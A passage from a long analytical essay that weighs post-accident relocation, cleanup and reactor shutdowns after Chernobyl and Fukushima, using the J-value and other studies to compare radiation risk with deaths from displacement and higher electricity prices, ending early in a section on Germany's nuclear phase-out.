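The most detailed case against these relocations uses the J-value (J for "judgement"). Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at Bristol, and his colleagues introduced it in 2006, building on the life-quality index that Canadian researchers developed in the 1990s. The index measures quality of life by people's income and the years they have to enjoy it. A safety measure adds years but reduces income, so it is worth buying only while the gain outweighs the loss.

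The version in Thomas and Waddington (2019), in *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value*, amounts to this:

Q = G^(1−ε) × X

- **Q** is the life quality of an average member of the population.
- **G** is average yearly income, for which they use gross domestic product per head.
- **X** is the average number of years that people now alive can expect to live.
- **ε** (epsilon) is risk aversion. It measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. At zero, an extra pound is worth the same to everyone. As ε approaches 1, a given percentage of income matters less and less beside the same percentage of remaining life.

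For small changes, the percentage change in Q is (1−ε) times the percentage change in income, plus the percentage change in life expectancy. Suppose a measure adds ΔX years to average life expectancy. Life quality stays level if each person gives up the following amount every year:

maximum yearly payment = G ÷ (1−ε) × ΔX ÷ X

The J-value is the actual yearly cost per person, C, divided by that maximum:

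J = (1−ε) × (X ÷ G) × (C ÷ ΔX)

If J is above 1, the measure costs more than the added life is worth. Thomas and Waddington work through the case of a chemical plant beside a British town of 10,000 people:

1. A severe accident would kill 100 residents and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Each resident therefore faces an extra yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000.
2. A protection system would make accidents a hundred times rarer for 25 years. This adds 2.75 days, or 0.00753 years, to average life expectancy.
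3. The system costs £9 million to install and £30,000 a year to maintain, which is equivalent to £953 per resident today. Spread with interest over the average remaining life of 41.64 years, this comes to £33.90 a year.
4. With G at £29,008 and ε at 0.91, the maximum yearly payment is £29,008 ÷ 0.09 × 0.00753 ÷ 41.64, or about £58.
5. J is 33.90 ÷ 58, or about 0.58, so the town should buy the system.

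These figures imply that a society should spend up to about £220,000 today for each year of life gained. Preventing a radiation cancer that takes 15 years of life would justify spending about £3.3 million, while preventing the death of a resident with the average 41.64 years left would justify about £9 million.

### Applying the J-value to the two accidents

Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents*, compared the cost of relocation with the life expectancy people would have lost by staying, allowing for radiation that took 70 years to decay to a low level. Their Chernobyl data came from a 1992 study of the countermeasures for the International Atomic Energy Agency and the European Community. They found that relocation at Chernobyl was worth its cost for people who would otherwise have lost about nine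 months of life expectancy or more.

| Relocation | People moved | Number justified | Loss from staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | about 116,000 | 31,000 to 72,000 | Over nine months for about a quarter of them |
| Chernobyl, from 1990 | 220,000 | None | Three months for the 900 people most at risk |
| Fukushima | 160,000 | None | About three months for the worst affected |

The researchers could justify moving only 9% to 22% of the 335,000 people relocated after Chernobyl. The lower figure counts only the people who would each have lost nine months of life expectancy by staying. The higher figure includes about 41,000 more people, because it keeps neighbours together by moving a whole community whenever at least 5% of its residents would have lost that much.

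The 1986 relocation was clearly right for some. Thomas concluded in *Process Safety and Environmental Protection*, as IFLScience reported, that 6% of those moved, about 7,000 people, would have lost more than three years of life expectancy by staying. The relocation of the 1990s is much harder to defend. By then residents had already received much of their dose, and about three-quarters of the caesium-134, which causes most of the early exposure from caesium, had decayed. The case against this relocation doesn't depend on the J-value alone, because the 1992 study also concluded that the radiological benefit didn't justify moving these 220,000 people.

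According to Thomas's *J-value Guidance on Radiation Risk for Government, Media and Public*, the worst-affected Fukushima residents would have lost about three months of life expectancy by staying for the six years it took their dose to fall to 20 mSv a year. The University of Bristol compares losses of this size with the four and a half months that the average Londoner loses to air pollution. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but Londoners get something in return for living in London, and the pollution was not suddenly imposed on them.

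The nine-month threshold depends on the cost of relocation. With the parameters from the chemical plant example, nine months of life expectancy is worth about a fifth of a person's income every year for the rest of their life. If a government could resettle people for a twentieth of their income a year, the threshold would fall to a little over two months, and some people at Fukushima would qualify.

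Two other teams in the project Thomas led reached similar conclusions by other methods. Mathematicians at the University of Manchester simulated hundreds of possible reactor accidents and found that relocation was not sensible in any of their expected cases. Researchers at the Open University modelled a severe accident at an imaginary reactor on the South Downs in England and found that only 620 people would need to move permanently.

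The J-value counts the cost of relocation in money, so it can leave out deaths that displacement causes. Fukushima Prefecture recorded about 2,100 disaster-related deaths that the earthquake and tsunami don't readily explain. If each victim lost five years of life (a guess based on how old most of them were), the loss averages 24 days for each of the 160,000 people who moved. By Oka's estimate of the harm from radiation, relocation would have had to spare the average person about 60 mSv to offset that loss. The emergency evacuation, rather than the years away, caused some of the deaths, so the break-even dose for relocation alone is lower.

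### Cleaning up instead

Thomas argues that governments should clean up contaminated places instead of emptying them. The companion paper, *J-value assessment of remediation measures* (Waddington, Thomas and colleagues, 2017), applied the J-value to soil treatment, urban decontamination and similar work after both accidents, and found many of the measures highly cost-effective.

Oka's results for Japan are much less favourable. He divided the cost of each measure by the years of life it saved, which he estimated using cancer risks from the Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors. Unlike ICRP, he did not halve those risks for low doses. Halving them would roughly double the cost per year of life saved for every measure.

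| Measure | Cost per year of life saved (million yen) |
|---|---|
| Ban on contaminated vegetables, 2011 | 8 in March, 51 in April, 100 in May |
| Washing the bark of persimmon trees | 37–180 |
| Treating fields to keep caesium out of rice | 250 and upwards, without limit |
| Ban on contaminated rice, 2011 | 300–1,000 |
| Decontaminating Naraha | 330–1,500 |

Oka takes a year of life to be worth 20 million yen, based on what Japanese people say or show they will pay for safety. At 2020 exchange rates that is roughly two-thirds of what the J-value allowed in the chemical plant example, so switching between the two standards would rescue few of these measures. Only the earliest vegetable ban passes. It was cheap because the vegetables were very contaminated: they averaged 4,000 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in March and only 180 in May. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.)

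Farmers in the city of Date spread potassium and zeolite on their rice fields and ploughed deeply to reduce the caesium in their crop. This achieved almost nothing for over three-quarters of them, whose 2011 rice already had no detectable caesium. Even for the 4% of the crop that improved most, the treatment cost about 250 million yen per year of life saved.

Food limits added to the cost. In April 2012 Japan's government cut the limit for most foods from 500 to 100 becquerels per kilogram, without studying what this would cost or how much risk it would remove. Officials expected the change to lower the median dose from food from 0.051 to 0.043 mSv a year, a reduction equal to about a day of natural background radiation. The new limit also undermined one of the cheaper measures, washing persimmon trees so that farmers could sell dried fruit again. It kept the fruit off the market until 2014,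 when much of the benefit of washing had already been lost.

Naraha's clean-up cost 57 billion yen, not counting long-term storage of the soil. Contractors filled 594,000 bags with soil and waste from 20 square kilometres. The clean-up halved the average dose on residential land, from 1.85 to 0.93 mSv a year as of the day the town reopened. Oka estimates that it will save 39 years of life among the 5,400 people he expected to return, or less than three days per person. The cost was about 10.6 million yen for each of them.

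Oka counts only the cancers prevented, which may understate the benefits of decontamination. If people would not have gone home without it, the benefits should also include the homes, shops and farms that came back into use. But even without the clean-up, Naraha's average dose would have been below 2 mSv a year, under the government's evacuation threshold of 20 mSv. The clean-up was aimed at a long-term target of 1 mSv, the bottom of ICRP's range of 1 to 20 mSv for people living in contaminated areas. In Oka's view, the government treated the lowest value in the range as a matter of fairness, although ICRP had meant countries to choose a value by weighing costs and benefits.

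Oka also compares Japan with the countries around Chernobyl, where measures such as improving pasture and giving cattle a caesium-binding compound cost roughly €20,000 to €40,000 for each person-sievert avoided. By his figures, avoiding one person-sievert saves about 1.1 years of life. The specialists he cites thought that more drastic work, such as decontamination, was worth considering only above about €100,000. Naraha's clean-up cost over a hundred times that per year of life saved. The gap is too large for income to explain, even though Japan is much richer and should be willing to pay more for safety. Part of the reason is that people near Chernobyl received far more of their dose from food, and exposure from food is cheaper to prevent than exposure from the ground. This may also be why Waddington and colleagues found many good clean-up measures while Oka found almost none.

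#### The case for waiting

Most of the lasting exposure at Fukushima came from caesium-134, which loses half its radioactivity in about two years, and caesium-137, which takes about thirty. Munro argues in *The Economics of Nuclear Decontamination* that a government can save money by letting the caesium-134 decay before starting cleanup.

Caesium-134 initially produces about 74% of the dose. On the decay curve that Munro uses, the total dose falls to 63% of its initial level after two years, 37% after five and 23% after ten. In pilot projects near Fukushima, each round of cleaning removed a roughly constant fraction of the remaining dose. Suppose each round halves the dose, about what Naraha's clean-up achieved, and the target is an eighth of the initial level. Cleaning immediately takes three rounds. If the government waits 8.75 years, decay alone cuts the dose to a quarter, so it needs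 only one round and pays for it later.

Homes, farms and roads stand idle while cleanup is delayed. Munro's model balances this loss against the saving from waiting, and in his main example the best delay is about 8.75 years. The best delay is longer where cleaning is expensive or contamination is heavy, and shorter where the land and buildings are valuable. In the model, the best choice for some places is to clean at once, and for others it is never to clean. Munro stresses that several inputs are very uncertain, though he finds that some delay is almost always worthwhile.

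His example assumes that people stay away until the cleaning is done. If long displacement also damages their health, the best delay is shorter. Delaying the cleaning is much easier to justify where people can live safely in the meantime, because they keep their homes while the caesium decays. This was probably true of much of Naraha by 2015.

### Disputes over the J-value

In 2009 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) commissioned Michael Spackman, an economist who had helped write the Treasury's guidance on appraisal, to review the J-value. In *Review of the J-value literature*, Spackman (2009) called the original papers "useful and impressive" but thought the method too simplistic to replace existing methods.

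Spackman mainly criticised the method used to estimate risk aversion. It assumes that people choose how to divide their lives between work and leisure, so the split reflects how they value income against time. The average person in a rich country spends about an eighth of life at work. Under the index, that split is the best possible only if 1−ε is one-seventh. Spackman thought the method ingenious but objected that few workers choose their own hours, let alone their retirement age, and that a national average of working time is only distantly related to anyone's attitude to a risk of death. He preferred to ask people about such risks or observe how they respond to them, as British departments already did.

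Thomas and Waddington answer that the British figure comes from a 1997 survey of 167 people, and that the survey's data show its method to be invalid. That would be a good reason to distrust the official figure, but it doesn't make the J-value right. They call their method "fully objective", yet its results are very sensitive to ε, and estimates of ε have changed. An earlier version of the J-value used an ε of about 0.82. Using that value instead of 0.91 doubles the J-value of the chemical plant's protection system to 1.16, which means the town should refuse to buy it.

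*Response to "Review of the J-value literature"* (Thomas and Jones, 2011) defended values of ε from 0.82 to 0.85 partly because they were within 20% of the government's central estimate of 1.0. This is weak support, because the formula depends on the difference between ε and 1. If ε were exactly 1, J would be zero for every safety measure, however expensive.

Thomas and Jones are more persuasive about delayed deaths. They point out that Spackman left out all eight J-value papers on radiation. The standard British method treats a person who dies at 70 from an exposure at 40 the same as a person killed outright at 40, although the first lived thirty years longer. Measuring loss of life expectancy distinguishes the two cases, which is essential for judging relocation. For anyone who wants to count years, Spackman suggests the fixed value per year of life that health economists use. This method,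 which Oka used, would also distinguish the two cases.

Two economists, Jones-Lee and Chilton, raised a different problem in 2017. They calculated that a promise to halve a 40-year-old's risk of dying at age 80 adds about six times as much to life expectancy as halving the same person's risk in the coming year, because the risk at 80 is so much higher. Many 40-year-olds might still prefer to be safer now, but the J-value counts only the total gain in life expectancy. Thomas and Waddington reply that removing a much larger risk would cost more, and that for equal reductions in risk the J-value favours the earlier one. Both points are true, but they don't answer the objection, because if the two options cost the same, the J-value favours the later one whatever the person wants. Since radiation causes harm decades after exposure, the J-value could be too favourable to relocation.

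Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson, who study the history and politics of nuclear technology, criticised the relocation study in the journal that published it. The journal also published the response, *Reply to Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson* (2018).

These disputes matter more for the 1986 relocation after Chernobyl than for the one in the 1990s. A modest change in ε could shift the number of people who should have left in 1986 by tens of thousands. But the threshold would have to fall from nine months to three before relocation became worthwhile for even the 900 people most at risk in the 1990s, and a modest change in ε would not lower it that far.

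### What life expectancy leaves out

People who leave a contaminated town lose their neighbours, their work, the family graves and often the company of relatives who settle elsewhere. Life expectancy figures include none of these losses, and relocation costs include only some of them.

Murakami (2019), in *Health Risks and Values*, tries to measure part of it. In Minamisoma and Soma, diabetes became 1.6 times as common among evacuees after the disaster, compared with 1.27 times among people who stayed. Murakami estimates that the additional diabetes shortened the life expectancy of people in their 40s to 70s by about 20 days, while cancer from radiation shortened it by less than one. He also estimates that psychological distress reduced adults' "happy life expectancy", the time a person can expect to live happily, by about 54 days, while radiation reduced it by about two.

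These comparisons show which harms were greater among people living in the region after the disaster, but not whether relocation was a mistake. Radiation doses were low partly because people had left the most contaminated places, and some of the diabetes and distress would have followed the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident even without relocation. In 13 municipalities that included the evacuated areas, the share of residents with severe distress fell from 14.6% in 2011 to 6.8% in 2016.

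Staying also causes harm that life expectancy doesn't measure. A family in a contaminated village may worry about every meal, stop using the forest and its vegetable garden, and be unable to sell its crops or its house. In 2011, 60% of the people surveyed around Fukushima thought radiation was likely to harm the health of their future children and grandchildren. In 2016, 36% still did, although the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation expected no discernible increase in heritable disease. People who held this belief were more likely to be distressed.

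Better information might relieve that fear, but only if people trust the source. The Soviet authorities kept maps of the contamination secret until 1989, so residents had good reason to doubt officials who then told them it was safe to stay. Moving people to ease their fear is a poor remedy if the move convinces them they are in danger. But an analyst who assigns no value to the fear will understate what some residents would gain by leaving.

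An average also doesn't show how much risk each person bears, and by that measure the nine-month threshold looks too high. At Oka's rate for people of all ages, losing nine months of life expectancy corresponds to a dose of very roughly 700 mSv, which at ICRP's 5% per sievert carries about a 1 in 30 chance of a fatal cancer. The Soviet government's own threshold for intervention was half that dose, 350 mSv over 70 years. Oka notes that a nuclear worker who received the maximum permitted dose throughout a career would lose about half a year, which ICRP regards as the most risk anyone should have to bear. The J-value would therefore leave some villagers, including children, with a greater loss than the law allows for workers who are paid to accept the risk. This is a good reason to have moved more than 31,000 people in 1986. It doesn't apply to the relocation of the 1990s or to Fukushima, where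 even the worst-affected residents stood to lose about three months.

### Letting residents choose

Murakami thinks that a dose threshold for compulsory relocation is paternalistic and can be justified only where the risk is plainly unacceptable. Some people want above all to avoid radiation, while others would rather accept it and go home, and he asks society to respect both. In the 1983 report behind the 20 mSv threshold, the Royal Society held that a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 might be tolerable if the person knows about the risk, gets some comparable benefit from it, and everything reasonable has been done to reduce it. Someone who chooses to return home with accurate dose readings could meet all three conditions, but someone whom the government orders to stay away cannot decide whether the benefit is worth the risk.

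The case for letting residents choose is strongest for older people. Oka estimates that a dose of 20 mSv shortens life expectancy by about two days for a person over 50 and about 26 days for a child under ten, so barring older people from their homes to avoid that dose protects them very little. Older people are also the most likely to have spent their lives in the town, and they made up about four-fifths of the residents who had returned to Naraha by early March 2017.

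Children can't consent, so their parents have to decide for them. Parents routinely accept risks of this size for their children, for example when they move to a city with dirtier air. The state has a stronger claim to overrule them when the expected loss is months or years of life, as it was in the worst villages around Chernobyl.

A household's choice also depends on what other people do. Naraha had 818 returned residents at the start of March 2017 and 1,508 at the end of the month, just before its primary and junior high schools reopened. A right to return is of little use to a family without a school or to a sick person without a doctor, and a town can't keep a school or a doctor for a handful of people. Those who stay when most of a village leaves face the same problem.

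Compensation rules can limit a family's choice about whether to return. If compensation stops when a family returns, it rewards staying away, but ending it for everyone when the government lifts the order may force poorer families to go back. A fixed sum that people keep wherever they live would avoid both problems. Where doses are too low for the government to require relocation, it could offer every household this sum, publish radiation measurements for each street, and let residents decide where to live.

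## Japan's reactor shutdown after 2011 and the price of electricity

At most about 160,000 people evacuated or relocated from the area around Fukushima Daiichi, but the shutdown that followed the accident affected everyone in Japan who paid an electricity bill. Within 14 months every reactor in the country had stopped, power companies were burning imported fuel instead, and electricity cost more. Two teams of economists have since estimated that thousands of people died because they used less heating or cooling, though both estimates are much less certain than the headlines about them suggested.

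### The shutdown and the price rises

Japan had 54 reactors in March 2011, of which 37 were running. The government ordered urgent shutdowns where the earthquake risk was high, and the others stopped over the following year, the last in May 2012. Two reactors at Ohi, in western Japan, restarted that July to relieve a shortage but stopped again in 2013, and no others restarted until August 2015.

Nuclear power fell from over 30% of Japan's electricity to zero, and fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88%, according to *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021). Power companies restarted old coal, gas and oil plants. Japan's industry ministry put the cost of replacing nuclear power at 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, or 0.65% of gross domestic product.

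Each of ten regional companies had a monopoly on household supply and needed the ministry's permission to raise its tariffs. Prices therefore rose in jumps, at different times and by different amounts:

| Region | Nuclear share, 2010 | Main replacement | Price rise, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 28% | Gas | 38% |
| Hokkaido | 44% | Coal and oil | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | Gas and oil | 29% |
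| Chugoku | 3% | Gas | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | None needed | 14% |

The price increase also depended on which fuel replaced nuclear power. Shikoku had relied on nuclear power almost as much as Hokkaido had, but it switched mostly to cheap coal, and its prices rose much less.

### From higher prices to deaths in cold weather

Neidell and colleagues treated these regional differences as a natural experiment. Households had no say in what their electricity company charged, and the size of the price increase depended largely on how much nuclear power it had used before the accident. If cold weather became deadlier where electricity prices rose most, higher prices are a plausible cause. The researchers collected monthly data on prices, household spending and deaths, along with hourly temperatures, for 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014.

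They first estimated how electricity use responded to price by comparing each city with itself in the same month of other years, after removing changes common to all the cities and any lasting change in a city's habits after the earthquake. Two months after a 10% price rise, households were using about 3% less electricity (an elasticity of −0.303, with a standard error of 0.108). The delay makes sense because households learn the price from the previous month's bill. The fall was about 2.5% in winter and 1.8% in summer, though the summer figure could be due to chance.

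Next they measured how temperature affects deaths. Compared with an hour at 15–19°C, an hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by 0.028%, so a full day below freezing raised it by about 0.67%. An hour at 0–4°C raised it by about as much as an hour below freezing. Cold narrows blood vessels and thickens the blood, and the clearest increase was in deaths from heart and circulatory disease. Heat had no clear effect, probably because over 90% of households in these cities had air conditioning.

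The last step tested whether cold did more harm when electricity cost more. Without its control variables, the equation is:

log M = Σ αᵢTᵢ + δ log P + Σ λᵢTᵢ log P

- **M** is the city's monthly death rate, adjusted for age.
- **Tᵢ** is the number of hours in temperature band i during that month and the one before.
- **P** is the price of electricity two months earlier.
- **αᵢ** and **δ** are the separate effects of temperature and price.
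- **λᵢ** measures how much the effect of temperature grows as the price rises.

For freezing hours, λ was 0.108 (standard error 0.038). On the same scale, a freezing hour's ordinary effect is 0.028. A 10% price rise therefore adds about 0.01, which increases a freezing hour's effect on deaths by over a third.

Neidell and colleagues then calculated the number of deaths:

1. The 21 cities had 35.2 million people and about 310,000 deaths a year.
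2. Freezing hours caused 1,683 of those deaths.
3. Prices rose by an average of 5.8% a year from 2011 to 2014, which accounts for 320 of the 1,683.
4. Four years at 320 deaths a year comes to 1,280.
5. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so dividing by 0.28 gives over 4,500 deaths nationally.

The last step assumes that people elsewhere respond to prices and cold as city residents do, and that they have the same weather. Within the sample, Sapporo, in Hokkaido, had 2,011 freezing hours a year, while the cities in the Tokyo region averaged 43. With about 1.9 million residents, Sapporo accounts for roughly three-fifths of the sample's total exposure to freezing hours.

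The rest of Japan is older and includes many cold rural areas, which could make the national toll higher than 4,500. But northern households are more likely to heat with kerosene or gas, so electricity prices should matter less to them. Leaving out Hokkaido doesn't remove the price effect (λ becomes 0.148, with a standard error of 0.072), so the pattern isn't limited to Sapporo. Most of the estimated deaths are probably in Sapporo, though, because so much of the freezing weather is there.

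### How reliable the estimate is

Neidell and colleagues don't give a margin of error for the number of deaths. The standard error of λ implies a 95% range of roughly 400 to 2,200 deaths in the cities, or 1,400 to 7,700 nationally, before allowing for any error in the scaling.

A more serious problem is that the estimated death total comes from a single temperature band. The researchers expected higher prices to increase deaths both in freezing hours and in hours at 0–4°C, because both temperature ranges raise mortality. The estimate for 0–4°C was slightly negative (−0.049, standard error 0.045), which is consistent with no effect, and they left it out of the total. But hours at 0–4°C are about five times as common as freezing hours, so including them would have made the total negative, implying that higher prices saved lives. That is hard to believe, but it is also hard to believe that a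 large effect just below freezing would disappear just above it.

The effect is also large for such a small change in behaviour. By the study's winter elasticity, a 5.8% price rise cuts electricity use by only about 1.4%, yet this accounts for almost a fifth of deaths from freezing weather. This could happen if the people who cut back were mainly frail and poor, but the spending data can't confirm it because they exclude people who live alone.

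The reactor shutdown caused only part of the price rise. Okinawa had no nuclear power and Chugoku had very little, but prices rose by about 15% in both. World oil prices passed $100 a barrel in 2012, partly because of unrest in the Middle East. If prices would have risen by 15% everywhere anyway, the shutdown caused about half of the increase in Kansai and three-fifths in Tokyo.

He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, reach a similar figure by a different method. They attribute 45% of the post-accident price rise to higher basic tariffs, 35% to the cost of imported fuel and 20% to a levy for renewable energy, and they think it very unlikely that the accident affected the last two. They may slightly understate the accident's effect, because a country that burns more imported fuel is more exposed when fuel prices rise. If the shutdown caused about half of the price rise, it also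 caused about half of the 4,500 deaths.

The calculation underestimates the death toll because it compares each year's prices only with the year before. A rise in 2012 counts towards deaths in 2012 but not in 2013, when households were still paying the higher price. Measuring every year against 2010 prices would multiply the total by about 2.5 if prices rose steadily and households never adapted.

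### The comparison with the accident

Neidell and colleagues compare their result with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation (a newspaper's count from March 2015) and a projected 130 from radiation. The total, 1,362, is slightly more than the 1,280 deaths they estimate for the cities. Their claim that higher prices caused more deaths than the accident therefore depends on extrapolating from the cities to the whole country.

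The evacuation figure was also out of date. The March 2016 newspaper article they cite already had a count of 1,368 in its headline. The disaster-related deaths that the earthquake and tsunami don't readily explain have since reached about 2,100. The national estimate of 4,500 deaths is still about twice that toll. But if the shutdown caused only half of those 4,500 deaths, the two tolls are about equal.

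Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi made the claim more forcefully in an earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). The abstract said that ending nuclear production had "contributed to more deaths than the accident itself". The text also said that the decision had caused "more harm than good". World Nuclear News, the nuclear industry's news service, used that phrase in its headline, *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*.

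The version in the *Journal of Health Economics* has a new title, and its abstract no longer compares the two tolls, although the introduction and results still do. The main estimates (the elasticity of −0.303, the λ of 0.108 and the 1,280 deaths) did not change. The researchers added some statistical checks and a conclusion that treats the accident risk more seriously. They write that a meltdown can be catastrophic and that Fukushima's low projected radiation toll does not guarantee a low toll from the next one.

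### Deaths from saving electricity

Higher prices were only one reason people used less electricity. With the reactors closed, Japan risked blackouts, so the government set regional targets for cutting summer demand and campaigned to meet them. According to *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan*, large users in the Tokyo and Tohoku areas had to cut their peak demand by 15% in summer 2011. The targets were voluntary for households. The government advised them to use fans where possible and otherwise to set air conditioners to 28°C. In those two areas, the average setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C that summer.

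He and Tanaka studied monthly deaths in 44 of Japan's 47 prefectures from 2008 to 2015, leaving out the three that the earthquake and tsunami damaged most. Their method resembles that of Neidell and colleagues, but they used each region's electricity-saving target instead of the price. The targets averaged 8.2% and were higher where companies had relied more on nuclear power. He and Tanaka tested whether extreme temperatures became deadlier in places with higher targets.

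Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that the electricity-saving campaigns increased deaths, mainly in summer and among people over 65. At the average electricity-saving target, the extra deaths from one day with a mean temperature above 30°C rose from about 0.09 to 0.25 per 100,000 people. For a day between 25 and 30°C, they rose from 0.04 to 0.10. He and Tanaka estimate that the campaigns caused about 7,710 premature deaths a year, about 60% of them in summer. The news site Context wrongly described all 7,710 as heat-related.

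Several checks suggest that the effect is real. Before the accident, heat showed no sign of becoming deadlier in the regions that later had high targets. When He and Tanaka randomly reassigned the targets 1,000 times, only about 1% of the results were as large as the real one. On hot days, ambulance journeys for heatstroke also rose more in regions with higher targets, which is direct evidence that people were overheating.

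The size of the toll is less certain because it depends on how long the harm is assumed to last. The published coefficients imply fewer than 2,000 deaths a year if only deaths in the same month as the heat or cold are counted, about 2,500 if the following month is included, and roughly 7,700 if a second month is added. He and Tanaka think the harm accumulates over a summer. But heat usually kills within days, so the tripling when the second month is added may partly reflect other causes.

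*Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found that a power cut in the Tokyo area had little effect on mortality. That is only weak evidence against He and Tanaka, because a power cut is much shorter than several summers of saving electricity.

#### Why the two tolls can't be added

Neidell and colleagues' national figure comes to about 1,140 deaths a year. Adding it to He and Tanaka's figure of 7,710 would count some deaths twice, because He and Tanaka use each region's saving target as a proxy for everything that reduced electricity use there, including higher prices. They calculate that prices explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in summer use and about 40% to 70% of the smaller fall in winter. This may be why Neidell and colleagues, who studied prices alone, found deaths from cold but not from heat.

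The campaigns to save electricity may have caused some of the deaths that Neidell and colleagues attribute to higher prices, because prices and savings targets both rose most in regions that had depended on nuclear power. The researchers control for each city's average death rate in each year, which removes any general effect of saving electricity but wouldn't remove an increase in the danger of cold weather in particular.

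### Was closing the reactors worth it?

Suppose the shutdown killed 2,000 people in four years through higher electricity prices. Judged on deaths alone, it was a mistake only if keeping the reactors running would have killed fewer. That depends on the expected harm from another accident. The deaths around Fukushima Daiichi don't count in the comparison, because closing a reactor in Hokkaido could not have prevented them.

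Japan had suffered one severe reactor accident in about four decades, which suggests very roughly a one in ten chance of another in four years. If the next accident killed as many people as the first, about 2,200, keeping the reactors open would have led to 220 expected deaths. The shutdown would have prevented as many deaths as it caused only if the next accident would have killed about 20,000 people.

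Replacement fuel also cost 12.4 trillion yen over four years. Paying that to avoid a one-in-ten chance of an accident makes sense only if the accident would cost at least 124 trillion yen, about a quarter of Japan's yearly economic output. A full comparison would combine the deaths with the money and include the misery of displacement. The shutdown removed only part of the risk, because the spent fuel stayed at the plants.

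But in 2011 officials had good reason to distrust the historical average. The accident had just shown that the operator and its regulator had badly underestimated the tsunami danger, and the same regulator had approved every other plant. The accident could also have been worse, as NAIIC concluded. If the chance of another accident was one in three, a toll of 6,000 would have justified the shutdown. Nobody could rule out a chance that high until someone re-examined the other reactors.

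This is a strong argument for closing the reactors while inspectors checked them for similar flaws, but a weaker one for keeping nearly all of them closed for over four years. Japan didn't have a new nuclear regulator until September 2012, or new safety standards until July 2013. Much of the delay therefore came from rebuilding the regulatory system, rather than from any danger inspectors had found at a particular plant. The government could have inspected the reactors in stages, starting where the shortage was worst and the earthquake risk lowest. The restart at Ohi eased the shortage in Kansai enough for the government to revise its electricity-saving targets.

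The government could also have prevented some of the deaths without restarting any reactors. National and local authorities already paid energy allowances to poor households, but Neidell and colleagues note that the rates stayed fixed throughout the period while prices rose. If an elderly household spent 10,000 yen a month on electricity in winter, refunding a 30% increase for five months would cost 15,000 yen. Doing this for the roughly 20 million households with a member over 65 would cost 300 billion yen a year, about a tenth of the cost of replacement fuel.

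A refund on each unit of electricity would have encouraged people to heat their homes, but it would also have raised demand when supplies were short. A fixed payment would have strained the grid less, though some people would have spent it on other things. In summer the cheapest protection was better advice, such as telling people over 65 to keep their air conditioners on while everyone else saved electricity. The deaths have to be weighed against the large blackouts that the campaigns helped prevent, which could have killed people too. Japan had rolling power cuts just after the earthquake but avoided large blackouts after that.

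Counting years of life instead of deaths would probably make the shutdown look less harmful. He and Tanaka assume that each victim would otherwise have lived another 13.9 years, the average for people over 65. People who die because a room is a few degrees too warm or too cold are likely to be frailer than average. If they had two years left, the loss would be a seventh as large. Other omissions make the harm look too small. Prices were still at least 10% above their earlier level after 2014. Neither toll includes deaths from smoke from the power plants that replaced the reactors, although He and Tanaka found no measurable rise in air pollution where saving targets were higher.

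On these figures, a pause for inspection was reasonable, but the long closure of the whole fleet probably caused more deaths than it prevented. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than the studies' death tolls suggest, because it depends on a price effect found in one temperature band, a heat effect that oddly grows over time, and a guess about the chance of another accident.

### Restarts by 2026

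Japan has 33 reactors left of the 54 it had in 2011. By April 2026, 15 of them, with a combined capacity of 14.6 gigawatts, had restarted, according to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association. The latest is Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, which began commercial operation on 16 April. It is the first reactor that TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, has restarted since the accident. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* lists another ten reactors in the approval process.

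The government now cites the price of electricity as a reason to restart reactors. Insurance Journal's *Japan’s TEPCO Restarts Nuclear Reactor for First Time Since Fukushima Disaster* (2026) quotes the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, as saying that the reactor is important for electricity prices and supply. Analysts expected Japan's liquefied natural gas imports to fall by 4 million tons in 2026, to 62 million, partly because of the additional nuclear power. The U.S. Energy Information Administration reports that Japan has generated less electricity from gas every year since 2017 as reactors have returned.

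Passing the safety review doesn't guarantee a restart. *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, from the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, reports that four reactors had approval but were not running in August 2025, and that restarts also need the cooperation of local communities. Two of the four were Kashiwazaki-Kariwa units 6 and 7, and TEPCO has put off restarting unit 7 until 2029 or 2030.

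## Germany's nuclear exit and the coal that replaced it

Germany also shut reactors in March 2011 but never restarted them, and it closed its last reactors in April 2023. Unlike Japan, it had enough other plants to meet demand, but many of them burned coal, and coal smoke kills people. The best-known estimate is that the early closures caused about 1,100 deaths a year.

### Three decisions in eleven years

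Nuclear power supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity before 2011. In 2000 Gerhard Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies to phase it out by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, which pushed the last closure into the 2030s. Her government ordered eight older reactors off the grid within days of the Fukushima accident, and by the end of May, after nationwide protests, it had restored the 2022 deadline.

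Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report for the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet and the Anthropocene Institute, list the closures:

| Final closure | Reactors | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | Biblis A and B, Brunsbüttel, Isar 1, Krümmel, Neckarwestheim 1, Philippsburg 1, Unterweser | 8.4 |
| June 2015 | Grafenrheinfeld | 1.3 |
| December 2017 | Gundremmingen B | 1.3 |
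| December 2019 | Philippsburg 2 | 1.4 |
| December 2021 | Brokdorf, Grohnde, Gundremmingen C | 4.1 |
| April 2023 | Isar 2, Emsland, Neckarwestheim 2 | 4.1 |

The last three ran a few months past the deadline because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

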